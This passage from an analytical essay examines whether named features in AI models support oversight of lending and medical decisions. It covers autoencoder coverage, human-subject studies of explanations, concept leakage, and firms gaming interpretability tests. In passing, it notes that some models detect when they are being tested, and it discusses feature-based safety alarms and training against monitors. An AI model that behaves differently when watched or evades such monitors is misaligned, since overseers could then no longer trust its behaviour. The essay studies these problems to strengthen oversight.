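Nobody has a good estimate of how much of a large model's behaviour is explained by correctly labelled features. Published figures measure other things. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, ordinary autoencoders rebuilt 85% of the variation in one layer of a small model, but the partly random ones rebuilt 79%. Both figures include every feature, whether or not its label is right. They also count all variation equally, even though a rare instruction to insert a flaw in code might account for almost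 none of it.

A second measure, closer to behaviour, is how much worse the model predicts text when researchers replace a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction. They compare this with the damage from replacing the activity with zeros. Suppose the model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.5 with the reconstruction, and rises to 12.0 with zeros. The reconstruction causes 0.5/10, or 5%, of the damage that zeros cause, so the researchers would report that it recovers 95% of the performance. But replacing a layer with zeros does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction can score well. A model with a loss of 2.5 could be far less capable than one with a loss of 2.0.

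The unnamed remainder therefore includes both activity that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce and features that it finds but people label wrongly or not at all. Published figures mostly measure the activity that isn't reproduced.

### What an auditor could certify

An auditor could still certify something useful about one feature, such as the "gambling" feature in Anna's case. The auditor would first specify the exact model and autoencoder and write down what the label covers, including whether lottery tickets count. She would then test the label on a realistic mix of applicants and report separately how often the feature activates for those with betting payments and for those without.

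The usual 20 examples are far too few, for the same reason that 20 lung patients were too few in the invented trial. The auditor needs about 300 consecutive correct predictions to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

Next, she would remove, strengthen and weaken the feature for many applicants, and compare the results with random changes of the same size. She might then certify that, for recent applicants with betting payments, setting this feature to zero raised the predicted risk in 88% of the cases she tested. That would be enough to stop the lender from telling most of these applicants that the feature counted against them. To check Anna's case, the lender could run the same test on her file.

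She could not certify that the model ignores gambling whenever the feature is inactive, because other features might carry the same information. The certificate would also stop being valid if the lender retrained the model or began lending to a very different group. These limits are tolerable for a letter about a feature that was active and changed the result, but they are much more serious for an alarm that treats an inactive "harmful plan" feature as a sign of safety.

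## Whether people oversee better when given the names

Even a correct name protects people only if someone uses it well. A loan officer could use it to stop a wrong refusal before the letter goes out, but has only a few minutes and already sees a suggestion on the screen. Anna could use it afterwards to contest the refusal, though she knows her own finances better than she knows the model. An auditor, who has time and many cases to compare, could use it to find a fault that affects thousands of applicants. Names might therefore help one of them and not the others. Most of the experiments concern people in the loan officer's position.

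### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with help from a simple additive formula. Some participants saw the formula's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

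People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who were given the eight-input version with its workings hidden, even though following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The last apartment in the test was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, and the same happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with ordinary American prices. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. Two later experiments support this. People who could see the weights corrected more when they had made their own estimate before seeing the model. When a note pointed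 out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

The study is weaker evidence about names than about readable calculations, because even the black-box groups could see the named inputs, such as the number of bathrooms. It suggests that a warning that an applicant is unlike most past borrowers may help a loan officer more than a list of weights.

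### Automation bias and time pressure

People using an automated assistant can miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, or accept a wrong suggestion without checking it. Both are forms of automation bias, which overlaps with anchoring, the habit of staying too close to the first number one sees.

Wrong suggestions from an AI can make people's judgments much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The system was simulated and made many mistakes,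 so these figures don't carry over directly to a hospital.

Time pressure should make the problem worse, because checking a suggestion takes attention and accepting it is quicker. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimates. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI made the experts more accurate on average. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had correctly judged alone whether the percentage was above or below 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing, got it wrong after seeing a wrong suggestion.

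The time limit didn't make these reversals more common, but it made them more serious. According to *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, their average error rose from 19 to 28 percentage points under the time limit. The AI caused 38 of these reversals in all and corrected only 29 initially wrong classifications. Other research is mixed, and Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation less when they were short of time. The FDA's caution about software for urgent decisions is therefore reasonable, but it is based on a tendency that varies with the task.

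### Biased advice with a heat map

An explanation might counter automation bias by showing that an AI's suggestion rests on something irrelevant. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. These clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray.

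Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped modestly or done slight harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the highlighted areas included plainly irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

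A smaller study had a similar result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports that the study's 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

Supporters of naming can reply that a heat map shows which part of an image affected a prediction but not which feature there mattered. A bright patch over the ribs could reflect bone density, a fracture or the way the patient was lying, and the clinician has to guess which. A clinician who was told "this prediction rests mainly on low bone density" would have much less to work out. On this view, poor results with heat maps are weak evidence about whether true, well-chosen names would help.

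The reply is fair, but people in the apartment experiments still missed the mistake even though "number of bathrooms" was an accurate, familiar name. A direct test would give clinicians the same biased model and show some of them heat maps and others accurate feature names. The closest experiments so far use concept bottleneck models and similar systems.

### Explanations in named concepts

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two experiments with 705 people in total. In one, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, helped by an AI model that based its decisions on six concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, participants told two species of sparrow apart, and the model used concepts such as "striped chest". The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds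 of help. Everyone judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two.

| Help given | Emails judged correctly | Birds judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the model's concepts as well as its prediction did not significantly change their overall accuracy in either task. More encouragingly for oversight, when the model misjudged an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its prediction. This 13-point gain applies to only a fifth of the emails, so it adds less than three points to overall accuracy and is easy to miss there. However, the difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.047), and the bird experiment found no significant difference on the items the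 model got wrong.

People used the editable concepts sensibly. In the bird task, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had detected wrongly and only 5% of the correct ones. But about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without those people, accuracy on birds rose to 86%, which was higher than in the group that saw only predictions, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The people who remained may have been more motivated, although Bogani and colleagues note that the same exclusion made no difference for emails.

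Specialists may get more from names because they already know the vocabulary. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images of skin lesions, first with an AI's prediction and then again with explanations based on features dermatologists use. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved and 20 got worse. Since the explanations always came second, some of the gain could have come from seeing the images again. An earlier related study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that such explanations made 116 clinicians more confident but no more accurate. Chanda and colleagues suggest the earlier system showed too many explanations, including ones it was unsure of, while theirs showed only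 its most confident ones.

Their system also predicts the diagnosis and the named features through separate outputs, so it may show a doctor a feature that is present in the lesion but had little to do with the diagnosis. The study is therefore a better test of whether relevant medical words help doctors than of whether knowing the model's actual reasons does.

With a true concept bottleneck, people can correct the concepts without improving the model's answers. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave one such model to 12 skin specialists and others to 104 people playing blackjack. Blackjack players who saw the concepts made better moves than those who saw only the model's advice. But when people corrected concepts, the model's answers mostly did not improve, even where the corrections were accurate,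 apparently because the model weighted the concepts differently from how people would. A specialist therefore needs to know how the model uses a concept as well as whether the concept is present.

None of these three studies varied only whether the names were true. They give some reason to expect names to help more than heat maps, but the benefits are small and depend on the task.

### Loan officers and employment counsellors

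In lending, people can act on the named factors behind an AI's prediction for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Participants in *Preference for Explainable AI* acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI that predicted default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or borrowers who weren't white, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less often when these seemed purely financial or left out demographic information.

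Names can also make people more confident without making them right. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes a field experiment in which counsellors at a public employment agency saw an algorithm's estimate of each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment and could override it. Some also saw how much each factor had contributed to the estimate. They became relatively more confident in the final assessment when those factors matched what they already believed caused unemployment. Wan, Belo and colleagues argue in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024), based on a field experiment in the same kind of service, that a factor that conflicts with a counsellor's beliefs can draw attention away from other relevant factors.

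Training and instructions may matter as much as the explanation. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when someone encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations. A lender could encourage such questioning with or without named features.

### What refused applicants do with reasons

Anna's position is different because she can check facts that the lender can't. If the letter mentions recent loan enquiries and she has made none, she has found an error without understanding the model. American notices exist partly to help people find such errors, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains.

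There is little evidence of how often this happens. CNNMoney's *denied credit* (2014) reports a survey by the credit-scoring company VantageScore in which almost half of lenders said unclear communication frustrated their customers, and only 10% translated their disclosures into Spanish. The survey is old, its respondents were lenders rather than applicants, and VantageScore was promoting its own website for explaining refusals.

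Newer studies mostly measure what people say they would do. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a study in which people in Japan imagined being refused a loan and rated five sets of changes that might reverse the decision. Their willingness to act was moderately related to the size of the changes, but nobody checked whether anyone would make them. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) notes that people generally find counterfactual explanations easier to act on than lists of influential factors, though a counterfactual that doesn't suit the person may be worse than a list. For example, Anna can do little with a statement about the age of her oldest account.

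Incomplete reasons can also waste an applicant's time. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) warns that someone who learns only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix that problem, reapply and be refused again. The study used language models as readers, so it can't show how often people make this mistake. Its recommendation to give every reason, or at least say that there are others, is still sensible.

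Explanations may even discourage people from contesting a decision. In two experiments, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) found that explanations of any kind increased both citizens' trust in the recommendations and their trusting behaviour. If an uninformative reason is as reassuring as a good one, some people with strong grounds for complaint may accept the decision.

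The Australian welfare case is still the best example of reasons helping people to contest decisions. Campaigners publicised the faulty averaging rule, and many people could then dispute their debts, but they relied on someone with time and expertise having already worked out what was wrong. Most applicants who receive a letter have no such help, which supports Vredenburgh's proposal to give them free access to experts.

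### Finding a fault that affects many people

Suppose one badly learned feature causes a lender to refuse 100 people wrongly each year. People in the email experiment overcame 68% of the model's errors. At that rate, loan officers would still let 32 of the wrongful refusals through. An auditor who recognised the feature just once could prevent all 100.

Auditors have found faults this way. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many hospital records. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of death. The prediction could go wrong if visiting habits changed, and staff might then treat a patient too late or unnecessarily. As with asthma in the pneumonia model, people could see the problem because the input had a plain name. These cases show that names can expose a fault, but they don't show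 how often this happens, because people rarely publish the faults they overlooked.

Experimental evidence that named concepts help people audit models is promising but mixed. Furby and colleagues describe research in which participants chose which concepts a model should stop using when concepts no longer occurred together in the way it had learned. The participants' choices worked better than random ones and nearly as well as automatic methods. Furby and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations based on concepts did worse than the alternatives for finding bias and predicting a model's output.

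Who carries out the audit also matters. In the lending experiment, the participants who avoided explanations had a financial reason not to know what the AI was penalising. A lender's staff could have the same reason, so a requirement to name features would probably achieve more if someone whose pay doesn't depend on the loans had to read the names.

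## Whether a requirement rewards models that only look interpretable

Even an auditor with no stake in the loans can judge only what the lender shows her. If the lender shows her a list of named features, she will rate it well for a good list, whether or not its decisions rest on those features. Suppose one lender takes a year to check that its stated reasons are true, while a competitor takes a week to make its reasons read well. A regulator who sees only the stated reasons has no grounds to prefer the first lender and may prefer the second.

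A model can end up only looking interpretable even if nobody intends it. Training adjusts a model towards whatever its developers measure, and developers keep the versions that score well. If they measure accuracy and the quality of the names, but not how much the decisions depend on the named features, the decisions can come to depend on those features less without anyone noticing.

### What a concept's decimals can carry

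A concept bottleneck model can look more interpretable than it is, even though it decides only from its named concepts. The concepts usually reach the step that makes the decision as numbers between 0 and 1, which can carry more information than a yes or no. Researchers call it concept leakage when a concept's value carries undeclared information, so that the concept no longer matches its name.

Suppose Anna's lender uses a bottleneck model that reads bank transactions and has one declared concept, "steady income". In training, the model's second step learned to grant a loan only if the value for "steady income" is at least 0.9.

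| Applicant | Steady income? | Pays betting companies? | Concept value | Rounded value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | yes | 0.73 | 1 | refused |
| Ben | yes | no | 0.98 | 1 | granted |
| Carla | no | yes | 0.04 | 0 | refused |
| Dev | no | no | 0.21 | 0 | refused |

An auditor who rounds the values will find that the model has judged everyone's income correctly. But the lender will tell Anna that her income isn't steady enough, which is false. She and Ben both have a steady income and differ only in the betting. The betting is the real reason for the decision, and it accounts for the gap between 0.98 and 0.73.

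Ordinary training can produce such values. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) reused Koh and colleagues' knee X-rays but gave each model only one of the ten concepts. The true value of a single concept predicts the severity grade with an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Models that learned both steps jointly had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. The single number must have carried a lot of information beyond the concept it was named for. When the researchers trained the first step without reference to the grade, the errors were 0.56 to 0.79, roughly the same as with the true values.

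Separate training doesn't always prevent leakage, though. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained a model on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". A second model then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first model's values for those concepts. Neither concept was true of any remaining digit, so the second model should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The value for "is a four" depends on how much a digit resembles a four, which varies from digit to digit.

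A missing concept makes the problem worse. In another of their experiments, the researchers declared only two of the three yes-or-no concepts that the right answer depended on. A network that used the true values of those two had an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, which would look like strong evidence that two concepts are enough.

### Measuring and reducing leakage

Leakage can be invisible in accuracy figures. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models with almost equal accuracy. In one pair, both models got essentially every concept and every answer right. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, which should have changed nothing, one model stayed as accurate as before, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points.

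They propose a score for each concept:

leakage = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*, *y*) − *I*(*c*, *y*)] / *H*(*y*)),

where *c* is the concept's true value, *ĉ* is the value the model predicts, *y* is the right answer, *I* is the information two quantities share, and *H*(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the answer. The score is above zero if the predicted value reveals more about the answer than the true value could. Suppose the four applicants in the table represent equally common types, and only Ben's type repays. The uncertainty about repayment is then 0.81 bits. Knowing whether someone has a steady income removes 0.31 of that, since it settles the matter for Carla and Dev but leaves even odds for the other two. The model's decimals remove all 0.81, so the leakage is 0.50/0.81, or about 0.62. A second score measures how much extra information the concepts' values carry about each other.

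Leakage was higher in 14 of 15 kinds of model when the researchers left out concepts that the task needed. It was also higher in 7 of 9 when the second step was a weighted sum but the true rule was more complicated. A law that demands a short list of familiar concepts and a simple formula pushes developers towards both causes of leakage.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to give the second step only yes-or-no values. Anna's 0.73 would round to 1, and she would get the loan. The model would lose accuracy if betting predicts default, but its decision would at least rest on the stated reason. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that rounding doesn't fully solve the problem, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture more about the input than people expect.

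*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* instead limits how much information the concepts can take from the input during training. It reports less leakage, even when the researchers removed many concepts. But it measures leakage with two older scores that Parisini and colleagues found unreliable. Both scores were well above zero for models whose design prevents leakage, and one tended to fall as leakage rose. The method may still work, but someone should check it with a better measure.

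*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. In the paper's example, a model with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed values identified 73% of birds correctly, while a model restricted to the 22 concepts identified 48%. The larger model was no less interpretable by the field's usual measures. It recognised the concepts about as well, and on average its five most heavily weighted inputs for a species included more than four of the restricted model's top five.

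This is a good argument for allowing unnamed information, but also a reason to be wary of the measures, because a regulator who relied on them could not tell a model limited to 22 named concepts from one with 500 unnamed extras. Much depends on whether the developer discloses the extras. A lender misleads Anna if it hides unnamed information inside "steady income", but not if it admits that its model uses that information.

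### Choosing the explanation

Lenders that explain an opaque model afterwards can improve their reasons more simply, by trying several explanation methods and reporting the most acceptable result. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports a survey in which 14 of 19 practitioners who used such methods had seen them give conflicting explanations in their work.

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a refused credit applicant who asks for a counterfactual explanation. The lender could include any feature it liked in the explanation by switching between explanation algorithms. This does little harm when both sides want the same thing, such as a doctor and a patient who both want the right diagnosis. But the lender may prefer a reason that the applicant won't dispute.

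Lenders also have to decide how to group their inputs, because a letter can't list a thousand of them. Suppose three inputs about Anna's cards each add 0.2 to her risk score, and her time at her address adds 0.3. If the lender lists inputs one by one, her time at her address is the main reason. If it groups the three card inputs as "card use", the group adds 0.6 and becomes the main reason. The grouping is harder to check in models such as boosted trees. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a group's contribution, measured directly, generally differs from the sum of its inputs' individual contributions.

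A regulator might respond by requiring the most faithful explanation, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* shows that accepted tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test is whether the model still reaches the same result when given only the stated reason. Another is whether the result changes when that reason is removed. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has either a short credit history or four bad accounts, and tells an applicant with both that she has too many bad accounts. The explanation passes the first test because the bad accounts are enough for a refusal, but fails the second because she would still be refused without them.

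The two tests check different claims, so neither is wrong. The paper recommends choosing between tests according to what the explanation is for, and tries this on an American bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons given in notices. The purpose of the notices justified some of the bank's choices but left others open, and lenders will settle those themselves if regulators don't.

### Choosing the model

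A firm can also choose between equally accurate models by how their reasons read. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between models that gave the same predictions. In 35% of them, the correlation between the two models' feature rankings was below 0.5. The disagreement was greatest between different kinds of model. For example, boosted trees can learn that education matters more for people with long experience, but a weighted sum of education and experience can't, so it has to divide the credit between them differently. In Thackshanaramana's illustration, two models rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main reason is prior convictions in one and age in the other.

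A court system that expected complaints about age could pick the first model. This isn't necessarily deceptive. If the model does rely on prior convictions, the stated reason is true, and a requirement that steered courts away from using age might be working as intended. But an input that sounds acceptable can be a proxy for one the firm would rather not mention.

The same freedom to choose between accurate models can also help applicants. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of credit card lenders whose scoring models contributed to worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. For most of the models they reviewed, examiners used automated methods to find alternatives that appeared to predict about as well and meaningfully reduce the disparities. They told the lenders to search for such models themselves. Regulators therefore shouldn't try to stop firms from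 making this choice, but could ask them to record which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them.

### Aiming at the score

If a regulator sets a target for a measure of interpretability, developers can train models to meet it, or build many models and submit the one that scores best. A measure that was informative before may then become much less so.

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, show how a score can mislead. They trained four kinds of concept-based model to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, and calculated the two leakage scores that Parisini and colleagues had proposed. One model scored almost zero on both because it decided from the picture and used its concepts only after someone had corrected one, so hidden information in its concepts would have been of little use. A regulator who rewarded low leakage would have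 picked the model whose named concepts had the least to do with its decisions.

Developers can also train models to make explanation methods agree more, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This could spare practitioners some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are correct, because two methods can make the same mistake.

*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that measures of explanation quality often reward proxies, such as how few features an explanation uses, without testing whether those features cause the output. It warns that "explanation theater", meaning persuasive stories that fail under scrutiny, could give auditors false confidence in a model's safety. Firms can give acceptable explanations for decisions they made on other grounds.

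### What examiners found at car lenders

These experiments show that well-named features can fail to reflect the real basis of a decision, but not how often firms take advantage of this. The best field evidence comes from the same CFPB report, published in January 2025. Examiners looked at car lenders using machine-learning models, some with more than a thousand input variables. The lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices to refused applicants complied with the law, including in how they selected the reasons. They also had not validated that their process for selecting reasons produced accurate results.

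The lenders had been just as casual about choosing inputs. They kept an input if their analysis suggested it improved accuracy at all, without having to work out by how much. Some of these inputs may have predicted characteristics such as race.

The examiners directed the lenders to test and validate their methods for choosing reasons. The lenders changed their policies and sent in reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing when the agency published its findings.

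The report establishes that at least one lender was sending people legally required reasons without knowing whether they were accurate, and that nobody had tested them until examiners asked. It includes no finding that any reason was false, or that anyone chose reasons for how they read. It also can't show how common the problem was, because it keeps lenders anonymous by referring to "institutions" in the plural even where a finding may concern only one.

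### Checks by an auditor

An auditor who can run the model can do much better than one who only reads the names. Skirzyński and colleagues check a bottleneck model by giving it back its own concept predictions, rounded to yes or no. No concept has changed, so the decisions shouldn't change either. In Anna's case, rounding 0.73 to 1 turns a refusal into an approval, which exposes the leak. Replacing 0.73 with the true value would have the same effect, but an auditor might then conclude that the model had simply misjudged her income.

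The check worked well on the robots. When another AI system labelled the training examples, a standard bottleneck lost 11 percentage points of accuracy on the robots whose values the researchers rounded. With correct labels for the concepts that determined a robot's type, the bottleneck lost no accuracy.

They also corrected concepts in photos of 25 bird species:

| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy after correcting every concept |
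|---|---|---|
| People | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| Another AI system | 84.8% | 44.5% |

The result comes from a single run, and noisy labelling held back the model trained on people's labels. Still, a regulator who compared only accuracy and lists of feature names would have chosen the second model, even though it got much worse when people gave it correct information.

Parisini and colleagues stress that a standard bottleneck has leaked information if correcting its concepts makes it less accurate, but that a model that improves may have leaked too. Developers can also train models to do well on this test. Parisini and colleagues studied models that practise on corrected concepts during training. On two of five datasets, the models had learned to store more information about the answer in whichever internal values a correction would switch on. Corrections then help partly because they release this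 information, so the model looks more responsive to the concept's meaning than it is.

The number of concepts the auditor corrects also matters. Espinosa Zarlenga had earlier proposed training models to do well once someone has corrected every concept. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) finds that this doesn't reliably prevent harm when someone corrects only a few concepts, which is all a busy doctor is likely to do. Adding a training penalty whenever one more correction makes the prediction worse substantially reduces the harm. An auditor should therefore correct concepts a few at a time and in different combinations.

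### Tests the developer hasn't seen

Developers can't train directly for a test they haven't seen, so a regulator could keep some measures secret. Grosse's sketch for Anthropic forbids training against the features that the alarm uses, for a similar reason. But companies are entitled to know what the law expects of them. A regulator could therefore publish the standard, for example that rounding a concept's value must not change the decision in more than 1% of cases, but withhold the test cases and the order in which it will correct concepts. It would also have to limit resubmissions, because a developer who can try 50 versions will learn a lot about a secret test from the results.

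For post-hoc explanations, the regulator would need to set the method, the comparison group and the grouping of inputs before the lender sees the resulting reasons. The lender could then no longer try different choices until the reasons looked better, though it would still have some freedom in choosing the model.

### Penalties for false reasons

Firms have less to gain from giving features plausible but false names if they can be punished for it. Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month*, a law firm's review of 2025, describes a student loan company's $2.5 million settlement with Massachusetts. The state's attorney general alleged that the company sent inaccurate adverse action notices, which prevented applicants from understanding their creditworthiness. But the case also concerned discrimination and a rule that automatically refused applicants based on immigration status, so we can't tell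 how much of the settlement was for the inaccurate notices.

A penalty deters only if someone is likely to detect the falsehood, and Anna can't detect it from her letter. Also, if a lender is liable only for reasons it knew to be false, its safest course is not to check them. A duty to validate the reasons, like the one the CFPB's examiners enforced, removes that advantage because the lender is then at fault for having no evidence.

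### Whether performance tests escape the problem

Developers can also game performance tests, by training on material that resembles the test or reporting only the trials that went well, and some models can detect when they are being tested. The risk that developers will game a naming requirement is therefore not enough reason on its own to drop it and judge models by results instead.

A model can also score better on a test while leaving experts less able to improve it. In the robot study, Skirzyński and colleagues restricted how a bottleneck could use one concept, "has knees", which it recognised no better than chance. Accuracy rose, so the restricted model would have done better on a standard test. But correcting every concept then added only one or two percentage points, compared with about eight without the restriction.

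Performance tests do have one large advantage, because a lender eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid, however well it has trained its model for the test. No comparable event reveals whether a stated reason was true. The advantage is limited in lending because refused applicants never get the chance to repay, so the lender sees its mistaken approvals but not most of its mistaken refusals.

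Pressure for accuracy also produces much of the leakage. Anna's value is 0.73 because the betting payments helped the model predict defaults. If the regulator dropped the naming requirement and looked only at accuracy, the lender would have just as much reason to use those payments. Anna would no longer receive a false explanation, but she would also have none to dispute.

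## What partial naming would justify

A rule that required a name for every decision-relevant feature would currently bar most large neural networks, but almost all would be allowed if only some features had to be named. The value of a partial list depends on what an auditor wants to conclude from it. The auditor may want to show that a model has a particular fault, that a particular decision depended on a named factor, or that the model contains nothing harmful. These conclusions require very different amounts of evidence about the unnamed features.

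### Showing that a fault is present

One verified feature is enough to show that a model has a fault. In the pneumonia project, doctors could see, without knowing what else the model had learned, that the asthma rule was unsafe for deciding whom to admit. Likewise, an auditor who finds that a lender's network marks applicants down for paying a dialysis clinic has found a fault, whether she can name 5% of the network's features or 95%.

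She does have to check the effect on the final decision, because another part of the network might detect large medical bills and cancel the penalty. The simplest test is to delete the clinic payments from some applicants' files and rerun the whole network. The result includes the effect of the unnamed part, so she doesn't need to understand that part.

### Showing that a decision turned on a named factor

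A lender that gives Anna a reason for her refusal needs more evidence, because something unnamed may have decided her case. Suppose the lender's network produces a score that is the sum of two parts,

score = named part + unnamed remainder,

and the lender refuses anyone who scores below zero. Suppose also that the two parts are independent and that each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. Let *c* be the named part's share of the variance in scores. The remainder reverses a decision when the named part alone points one way and the total points the other. The share of decisions it reverses is

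arcsin(√(1 − *c*)) / π.

The formula can be derived by plotting each applicant as a point, with the named part on the horizontal axis and the remainder on the vertical axis, both rescaled to have the same spread. The points form a round cloud, so the share of applicants in any wedge from the centre depends only on the wedge's angle. The reversed decisions fill two opposite wedges between the line where the named part is zero and the line where the score is zero. Each wedge has an angle of arcsin(√(1 − *c*)), and dividing the sum of the two angles by the full circle of 2π gives the formula.

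The remainder reverses about 15% of decisions when *c* is 0.80, 7% when it is 0.95 and 3% when it is 0.99. The rate falls slowly because it depends on the square root of the remainder's variance. A lender could truthfully report that its named features account for 99% of the variation in scores, but about one decision in 31 would have gone the other way on those features alone.

Two refused applicants show the difference this makes. The named part has a standard deviation of 1 and the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.5, so *c* is 1²/(1² + 0.5²), or 0.80.

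| Applicant | Named part | Remainder | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | −2.0 | +0.3 | −1.7 | refused |
| Anna | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | refused |

Ella would have been refused with almost any remainder. To get the loan, she would need a remainder above 2.0, which is four standard deviations above the average and occurs in about one applicant in 30,000. The lender can therefore give her the named reasons with confidence. Anna was refused even though her named features favoured her overall, and she would have got the loan with an average remainder. A letter that listed only named reasons would leave out the remainder, which decided her case.

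The lender could still give Anna a true counterfactual by rerunning the whole network, however large the remainder is. But even if lower card use would have got her the loan, card use wasn't necessarily the main reason for the refusal.

A lender that can switch off the remainder can count the reversals instead of estimating them from the normal distribution. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* proposes this for models that combine named concepts with a side channel. The method replaces the side channel's contribution with one that doesn't depend on the individual case, such as its average over the training data, and reports the share of decisions that stay the same, which is one minus the reversal rate. With 1,000 test cases, the figure is accurate to within about four percentage points at 95% confidence, so if the measured reversal rate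 is 7%, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 11%.

Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even on a task where the named concepts contained everything the model needed. When the researchers penalised that reliance in a model that judged whether faces looked young, much of the weight moved to named concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. Some of the remainder may therefore come from how models are trained, and developers may be able to reduce it with little loss of accuracy. But they should count a concept as named only if it carries no information beyond what its name describes. Otherwise they could shrink the measured remainder by hiding it inside the concepts.

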